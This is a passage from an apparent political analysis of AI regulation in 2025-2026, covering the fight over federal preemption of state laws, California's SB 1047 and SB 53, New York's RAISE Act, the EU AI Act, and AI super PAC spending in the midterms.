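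Several opponents did not object to preemption in principle. Blackburn said states must stay free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. Paxton wanted Congress to set limited rules on national security and interstate commerce and leave the rest to the states. But Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, raised an objection that no federal chatbot standard would resolve. He told Transformer that the attempt to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

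The catastrophic-risk camp mostly benefited from other people's arguments. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* concluded that the opposition that killed the provision had "essentially nothing to do with" the writer's main worries.

### Why the right divided

In January 2026 the journalist Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The accelerationists, whom she associated with Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three had united against them. Populists feared for jobs and manufacturing, national security conservatives feared Chinese influence in AI, and pro-family groups pointed to teenage suicides and deepfake pornography.

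Many conservatives believed that social media companies had stifled their speech during the pandemic and around elections, and AP found them unwilling to give the same industry a free pass on AI. Thierer, who was on the losing side, called animus towards Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Other conservatives defended states' rights. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also described an evangelical view that God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them.

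Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, offers an explanation based on what each group contributes to the Republican Party. Religious conservatives and populists who care about jobs bring voters in states that Republicans need. The Tech Right brings money, expertise and business connections, but it has few voters, and most of them live in California. So it does best inside the White House, on subjects the public ignores, and worst in Congress, where members have to face religious conservative and populist voters. Leicht thinks this also explains why David Sacks attacked effective altruists more than populists who were more hostile to technology. No Republican senator was an effective altruist, so the attacks did not start a fight within the party. This is a guess about motive, and Sacks may instead have disagreed with effective altruists more.

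The split continued after the Senate vote. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. One local race can't show how many people were voting about AI, but opposing the White House on the issue did not keep him from winning.

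In May, Bannon, Steinhauser and more than 60 other Trump allies went further and asked the president to have AI models vetted before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view in the White House was against this, and that even officials who favoured testing models had backed away from requiring government approval.

### The defence bill and the executive order

After losing in July 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the annual defence authorisation bill. Most federal AI legislation enacted since ChatGPT's release has been part of these bills, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, hoping to stop new rules in New York and California, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported.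 Major AI developers supported them, arguing that state-by-state rules would slow innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*.

Much of the earlier opposition came together again. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected, and more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress, according to The Washington Stand, a religious-conservative outlet. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers among the opponents. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but said he was still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that it had never been clear what the text would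 be, so few opponents can have read it.

Nine days later Trump signed his executive order. Besides creating the litigation task force and threatening states' broadband money, he told the commerce secretary to publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national AI policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The evaluation was also meant to identify laws that require "ideological bias" or make models alter truthful answers, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The complaint about bias had been much less prominent in the summer, when supporters talked mostly about China and start-ups.

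The order also made exceptions. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, lists child safety, state governments' own purchases of AI, and data centre infrastructure as areas where states could still go further than federal policy. Blackburn, Paxton and many religious groups had stressed child safety, so exempting it gives them less reason to fight preemption. It does nothing for people worried about biased hiring software or extinction. Supporters of preemption kept offering such exceptions in 2026.

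### Preemption in 2026

The administration tried several approaches after the order. In March it published its request for a national standard, which Alan Butler's privacy group, EPIC, called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the commission's theory or the president's task force would produce a court ruling.

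Congress moved towards a bargain instead. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad draft that would have blocked state laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the block in court.

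On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require audits and transparency reports from the largest developers, covering only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would bar states from adding to those companies' obligations, but states would keep their rules for people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy.

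The bill resembles a trade that Leicht and the policy analyst Dean Ball had recommended, in which safety advocates accept preemption in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. Leicht warned safety advocates that if they helped the populists push out the Tech Right, they might end up with officials who understood AI less well and had adopted safety proposals only incidentally. He also thought the Tech Right was wasting its limited political strength on safety advocates. The trade would divide the alliance against preemption, since legislators such as Fiefia would lose out.

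### After the November 2026 elections

The elections made a ceiling on state laws much harder to pass. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trahan's November version would turn the FRONTIER Act's clause into a floor and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

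She will still need some Republicans. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump can veto whatever passes, and neither chamber has the two-thirds majority to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this constraint as a way to get a light-touch law. Congress is more likely to pass no comprehensive law for some time. Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagree about preemption, but when they met in December, none of them expected a comprehensive law within a year.

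The executive order remains in force. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the administration keeps the task force and its other tools, because none of them needed a new law. Congress can hold hearings and refuse to fund some of this work. So the states keep their powers for now, but if they use those powers, they still face lawsuits and the loss of grants.

### Why the opponents won in Congress

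The moratorium's opponents had an advantage because they only needed Congress to leave the law as it was, while its supporters needed both chambers to change it. It may also have helped that people can agree to block a proposal more easily than they can agree on a programme, since Bannon and Cantwell could reject the moratorium without settling what AI rules should contain. This was a smaller difference between the two sides, because the supporters also wanted to block something, state regulation, and had no agreed federal programme to replace it.

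The executive order helps to separate these explanations. The alliance that kept preemption out of the defence bill was just as broad nine days later, on 11 December, but it had no vote on the order the president signed. In Utah, the White House was the side opposing a change, and a letter was apparently enough to defeat a popular bill. In each case the side that could block a change won, which suggests that the ability to block mattered more than the breadth of the alliance.

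Leicht argues instead that the Tech Right wins only when few people are watching. The moratorium's history supports him. It passed the House before Greene and others noticed it, then collapsed in the Senate after weeks of phone calls and letters. Leicht adds that the Tech Right withdrew early because it could see that it would lose a public fight.

This attention came from governors, activists, child-safety groups and Bannon's audience, who were few compared with the electorate but knew which senators to call. Voters still ranked AI well below inflation and health care, and Leicht himself thought public interest was too low in 2025 for anything but vague polling. The attention did not prevent the executive order, though it may have produced the exception for child safety.

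Both explanations are probably partly right. Under Senate rules, a handful of Republicans could defeat the moratorium. Organised pressure gave them a reason to do so, and Cruz's decision to involve broadband money gave them another. The money was probably not essential, because opponents of the defence-bill provision won mainly by defending the powers of states.

The next Congress will better show how much public attention matters. In the midterm exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If attention matters more than the power to block, it should now help the alliance's members pass laws as well as stop them. If the power to block matters more, Trump and a minority of senators should be able to stop most of what the new majority proposes.

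### Whether the allies have agreed on any law

The Take It Down Act shows that almost everyone in Congress opposes nonconsensual deepfake sexual images, but it is weak evidence of what Bannon and the unions could pass together. Chris MacKenzie, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safeguards, cites the act as proof that the two parties can legislate together. Congress passed it early in 2025 to stop the spread of such images, before the moratorium vote and with the support of Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* lists it among his legislative victories.

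Since then, members of the alliance have made joint proposals but passed none of them. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy wrote a bill to let victims sue when AI agents hack them. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, though they now disagree about its central clause. The letter that Bannon and Steinhauser signed in May went beyond joint opposition by uniting populists and a catastrophic-risk group behind a specific demand. But Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, which is a much bigger step than vetting and relies on the kind of permanent regulator that many conservatives distrust.

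Two measures had better prospects in early December 2026. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the new defence bill, and the Senate had voted 73–25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the electricity costs of data centres. National security conservatives lead the campaign for chip limits, and people with no opinion on state AI laws also worry about electricity bills, so neither measure is a product of the alliance against preemption.

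The allies have also had little need to agree on policy. Because they preserved the states' powers, Texas can protect children while California imposes duties on the largest developers, and neither has to accept the other's programme. Fiefia and a Vermont Democrat jointly lead a national task force of state lawmakers on AI, so there is some cooperation on legislation at the state level.

Children's online safety is the most likely subject for a bipartisan federal law, and Blackburn had worked on it with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal before the moratorium fight began. But the dispute over overriding state laws could return there too. Blackburn described the Kids Online Safety Act as preemptive and saw that as an advantage, while most Democrats want federal rules that let states go further.

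## Competing over laws, agencies and the definition of the problem

Because Congress left AI rules to the states, the argument over their content moved to state legislatures. Coalitions there argue about the duties in each bill and about who can change those duties later.

California's SB 1047 shows why the second argument matters. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, describes a version of the bill that would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. From 2027, this office could have changed the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. It would also have accredited auditors and charged developers fees. Only the legislature could have changed the bill's $100 million cost threshold, but a coalition with influence over the office could still have shaped the rules for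 years without winning another vote.

This kind of power is unusually valuable in AI policy because legislators writing a bill in 2024 could not know which models would be dangerous in 2030. For the same reason, someone who distrusts regulators may object more to the office that would hold this power than to any duty in the bill.

### Problems, tools, witnesses and subsystems

Even before there is an agency to control, coalitions compete over what the problem is, which policy tool suits it, whose testimony counts and which policy subsystem handles it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, examines how these choices make a new issue partisan or keep it from becoming partisan.

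They began by emailing a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. In all, 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. No one from California or Texas replied. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

The parties agreed on general questions. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI instead of waiting, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans). The parties disagreed about what the government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans chose formal regulation, and Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of building the government's own AI capacity and expertise. The gap also varied by use of AI. Half of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans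 thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, while the parties were close together on social media recommendations and self-driving cars.

The sample contained only about 43 Democrats, so a single answer could move their figure by more than two points. A survey of that size can detect a 30-point gap but not a 6-point gap. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also care more about it than their colleagues. The survey therefore provides stronger evidence of disagreement over the size of government than of agreement on everything else.

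The researchers then studied four laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, using votes and testimony from hearings.

| Law | Main argument | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: algorithms that assess defendants before trial | Began with bias, ended with transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021: AI in hiring | Notice and consent, then reports on applicants' race | Bipartisan, then some Republican opposition |
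| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party-line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition by police and schools | Several risks, with discrimination one among them | Bipartisan, with Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill originally required officials to show that the algorithms were free of bias. One legislator denied that such bias existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys called the bill "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that the existing bail system was the real unfairness. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, responded by focusing instead on the "black box", because outsiders could not see how much weight the software gave each factor. The bill barely got out of committee. After Chaney removed the bias requirement and kept the public's right to inspect the tools, both chambers passed it unanimously.

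The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, had helped draft the bill. These companies lose business when courts use algorithms to release more people without bail, so they were the bootleggers in Yandle's sense. Their motive does not make transparency a bad idea, but it helps explain why a Republican legislature was willing to regulate.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed through its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment added a reporting requirement. Employers who relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment contained no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans still voted against it.

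The researchers suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen notice and consent as a first step, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to accept AI in hiring and avoid stronger rules. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would help employers justify using the systems.

The two Colorado laws are the most useful comparison because the same legislature passed them a year apart. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. In 2022 academics were the largest group of witnesses, and all six supported restrictions on facial recognition. Only two witnesses opposed the 2022 bill, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview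 AI. Potential users of the technology were divided, and the police chiefs' association wanted a pause on buying more of it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

The facial recognition law was stricter, since it paused purchases, while the insurance law asked companies to test themselves and report. Objections to strict rules therefore can't fully explain the party-line vote in 2021. The academics may have made the difference, or Republicans may be more willing to restrict government than businesses. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

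### Subsystem shopping

The researchers call one strategy in these cases "subsystem shopping", which means presenting an issue as part of whichever policy area offers the best chance of winning. Chaney did this in Idaho by talking about technology and society in general, which drew attention away from criminal justice. An American Civil Liberties Union witness helped by describing a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Colorado's 2022 bill covered schools as well as police, so the usual party positions on crime did not fit it neatly.

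Venue shopping is an older and better-known strategy, in which a group takes its cause to the institution most likely to support it. Supporters of preemption did this when they turned from Congress to the president. Subsystem shopping can happen within a single institution. The same legislators vote on the same bill, but they think of it as a question about schools or privacy, so they listen to different witnesses and start from different loyalties.

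The strategy works best while a subject is new, because an established one already has experts, lobbyists and party positions. The researchers expect the strategy to get harder to use for AI as developers coordinate their lobbying. They acknowledge that they studied only bills that passed, so if a badly chosen subsystem usually kills a bill, the clearest examples would be missing from their study.

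### SB 1047 and the argument over evidence

Party affiliation explains little of what happened in California. The state Senate passed SB 1047 32 to 1, and both its author, Scott Wiener, and the governor who vetoed it were Democrats. The four choices mattered there too, but they divided technology companies and their allies from groups that wanted oversight.

SB 1047's sponsors defined the problem as the risk of catastrophe. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from the catastrophic-risk camp; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress led the opposition.

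In August 2024 Wiener made major concessions, which Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, lists from the sponsors' side in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to an existing agency, but he kept a supervisory board and enlarged it from five members to nine. The state could now seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model would have no duties, and no agency could change that figure.

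With that last change, the coalition gave up future power as well as present rules. But other amendments strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and auditors to follow binding regulations instead of guidance.

Anthropic had asked for changes including the removal of "broad pre-harm enforcement". ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* (2024) quoted Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not all of them. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

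The sponsors gave up very little when Wiener removed the bill's perjury penalty. The original bill made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury in California requires a person to willfully state something they know is false. Removing the penalty deprived opponents of an effective slogan.

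Newsom accepted much of the sponsors' case in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), agreeing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill decided which systems were risky. It used the cost and computing power behind a model, whereas he wanted to consider whether the model was used in dangerous settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

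That standard favours people who worry about harms that have already happened. A discriminatory hiring tool leaves evidence, while a catastrophe that has never happened can only be inferred from tests and forecasts. Newsom's standard was a reasonable guard against regulating imaginary dangers, but applied strictly it would rule out the early action on unprecedented dangers that he also said he wanted.

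### SB 53 and what its supporters gave up

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which passed the Senate 37–0.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a broader group of supporters than the catastrophic-risk camp, including the state's union federation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of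 Commerce, TechNet and CCIA said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

By then the supporters had given up a lot to reduce opposition. They dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would send the legislature recommendations each year.

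A duty to disclose survived. The largest developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and then do what they have published, but the law doesn't set the standard they must meet. Developers also have to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters. Wiener's first bill would have created a new AI regulator. His switch to an existing agency resembles subsystem shopping, and it removed the complaint about a new bureaucracy.

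Both sides cited the working group's report. Anthropic praised the bill for following the report's principle of "trust but verify". The business groups quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size, arguing that a small firm such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential and possibly risky model. CCIA signed that argument, but it stresses the burden on small firms when it argues for preemption. The two claims are compatible, but both would help CCIA's large members.

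### New York's RAISE Act and the question of auditors

While California was still amending SB 53, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill by Assemblyman Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The California Assembly committee compared the two bills. The figures for SB 1047 come from the committee's earlier analysis.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as the legislature passed it |
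|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York kept its shorter deadline but moved close to California on penalties. Once one large state settles on a figure, the industry can ask the next state to match it, so a concession in one legislature can weaken supporters' position in another.

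Other California bills dealt with auditing itself, including who could do it. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Developers might welcome this arrangement, while critics of corporate power would worry that companies would choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors. A public register would make auditors easier to check but would not stop developers from paying them.

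### A renamed institute and a voluntary accord

Newsom's veto message had cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as an example of evidence-based policy. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Vice President JD Vance had expressed the same change of priorities that February at a summit in Paris, where he said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" and not AI safety.

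Congress had never established the institute by statute, so the administration could change its name or purpose without a vote. The name alone is weak evidence of what its staff now do. But the episode shows the risk of relying on an agency that a rival coalition can inherit. The administration might still prefer to keep such an agency, since a working agency with technical staff is useful to whoever runs it.

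On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

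The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53's supporters had dropped from the bill a year earlier to placate industry opponents. A company has less to fear from an auditor when it can leave the arrangement without penalty. The accord's supporters could fairly answer that an imperfect audit soon is better than a mandate that Congress never passes. The accord's value will depend on whether the auditors can publish unwelcome findings and on what happens to a company that ignores the findings.

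### Two definitions of AI in one European law

The European Union wrote two definitions of the problem into its AI Act. Boine traces the older one to scandals that began around 2016. In one, Amazon built a hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". In another, the Dutch tax authority's software wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Officials drafting the Act therefore thought of AI as software that makes decisions about people. They imposed special duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit, policing and migration control, which are the main concerns of the present-harms camp.

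ChatGPT did not fit that list, because people could use it for almost anything. It appeared when the Act was already well advanced, and legislators had little evidence about the harms of such systems. Boine writes that legislators turned to AI safety researchers, who had followed OpenAI for years and believed that training models with more computing power makes them more capable. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess risks, test the model against attacks and report incidents.

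Her account fits the Act's structure well, though she cites no record of who advised whom. She also points out that both definitions can miss a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, because it may use too little computing power to meet the threshold and isn't on the high-risk list.

Lake compared the 2020 consultation with the Act's final text and found that beliefs about oversight and administrative responsibility survived more visibly than broad ethical or strategic claims. He attributes this to legal drafting, because officials need duties that someone can enforce. If he is right, a camp gains an advantage when it can turn its fears into a checklist or a number, as AI safety researchers did with computing power. Lake compares only the beginning and the end of the process, so he cannot show who persuaded whom.

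The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later, which gave its opponents time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a partial retreat from regulation in Brussels and attributed it partly to concerns, which it considered legitimate, that strict rules would leave Europe behind. In *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, Rodelli and Chander (2025), who work for digital rights and racial justice organisations, blamed a "deregulatory agenda", the transatlantic race for AI supremacy and militarisation.

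In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from December 2026. The delay applies to the part of the Act that grew out of the hiring and welfare scandals, while the new ban is one that few people would publicly oppose. The duties remain law, but companies have more time to prepare for them, and opponents have more time to seek another change before they apply.

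## Election money as a tool of coalition rivalry

A coalition that can't get the laws it wants from sitting legislators can try to replace them. Two networks of super PACs set out to do this over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Investors and executives who want lighter rules funded Leading the Future, while Anthropic, its staff and others who worry about advanced AI funded much of Public First.

### Two networks built the same way

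Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First followed a few months later to counter it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The outline below draws on HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, and Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in elections.

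| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Former representatives Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican) |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
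| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through the nonprofit |
| Main demand | One national framework in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards, with states free to write their own |

The two sides are closer on policy than their competing ads suggest. Both accept some guardrails and agree on the need to protect children online, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. They disagree most about preemption. Public First also wants whistleblowers to have legal protection and developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, according to The Texas Tribune.

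Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) add up to less. In July, Citation Needed put the total for the network's three super PACs at $75.8 million. Unpaid pledges and gifts to the network's nonprofit may explain the difference. The network also has a reason to announce the larger figure if it wants politicians to fear it.

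### The theory of deterrence

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. As Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, the method is to raise a very large fund, punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and give generously to allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

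Spending against one legislator is meant to influence hundreds of others. Spending $8 million in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $3.5 billion, more than sixty times what Leading the Future spent on the whole election. A network that spends $8 million once gets much of the same effect if the other members draw the lesson. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, made this point about Leading the Future's first target, Alex Bores, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). She said one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but the spending sent a message to other candidates. Kovacevich described a matching promise from the other side, that politicians who lead the push for regulation can count on Public First's support.

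For the threat to work, other politicians have to know who paid for the attack, believe that the same people could target them, and think that it did damage. Voters don't have to know about the threat, which helps explain why the advertisements rarely mentioned AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing a spot that called the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". The Texas Tribune attributes this to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby. Fairshake's affiliates likewise left crypto out of their 2024 advertisements in battleground races, according to Fortune (2024). Candidates can learn from public filings who is helping or attacking them, so a network can run advertisements about policing or the cost of living and still get its message to Congress.

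However, a candidate who wins after advertisements that don't mention AI has no mandate from voters on the issue, and the network can't claim that the public agrees with its position.

Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because a frightened legislator may never write the bill. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes the remark that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". Silence alone is weak evidence of deterrence, since most legislators have never said much about AI.

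### New York's 12th district

Before he co-wrote the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, Bores worked at the data company Palantir, which he left over its contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities*. When Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire, Bores ran for his Manhattan seat. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June primary was the decisive contest.

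Think Big spent just over $8 million against him. Estimates of spending on his side vary. HR NEWS reports $13.2 million for Public First's network, NDTV Profit gives $15 million, and Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety. The lowest figure fits best with Sledge's analysis of FEC records, which found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race.

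Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 percent and Bores 35. Leading the Future succeeded if its aim was to keep Bores out of Congress, but it is doubtful that its money was the reason, since more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Lasher was the expected winner, with endorsements from Nadler and Governor Hochul and a $10 million contribution from former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg.

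The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with lifting Bores to within a few thousand votes of the seat, and noted that the network did not celebrate the result. But Calvin sided with Bores, and a candidate with $13 million or more behind him would probably have risen anyway. Nobody can separate the effects of the attacks and the support, because both came in the same months.

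The result also did little to advance the policy that Leading the Future wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. The candidate Public First had funded lost. Kovacevich thought the group had wanted to be able to say that it had elected a prominent advocate of regulation.

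Other politicians could have learned from the race that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of attacks, but also that the attacks can make an obscure state legislator famous and bring in even more money to defend him. On the same day, Fiefia won his Utah primary after campaigning against AI money. Leading the Future also lost some donors because of the race. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

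### The November results

NDTV Profit reported a few days after the election that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two of its races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The same report put spending at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or more than $117 million combined. FEC filings provide a check on the spending figures but not on the win counts. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which found that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Part of the gap is probably spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race, and on advertising that does not count as election spending.

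A political group's success rate means little if most of the candidates it backs were going to win anyway. A spokesman for the crypto group Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group had won all 74 races with a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake and other crypto groups also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won.

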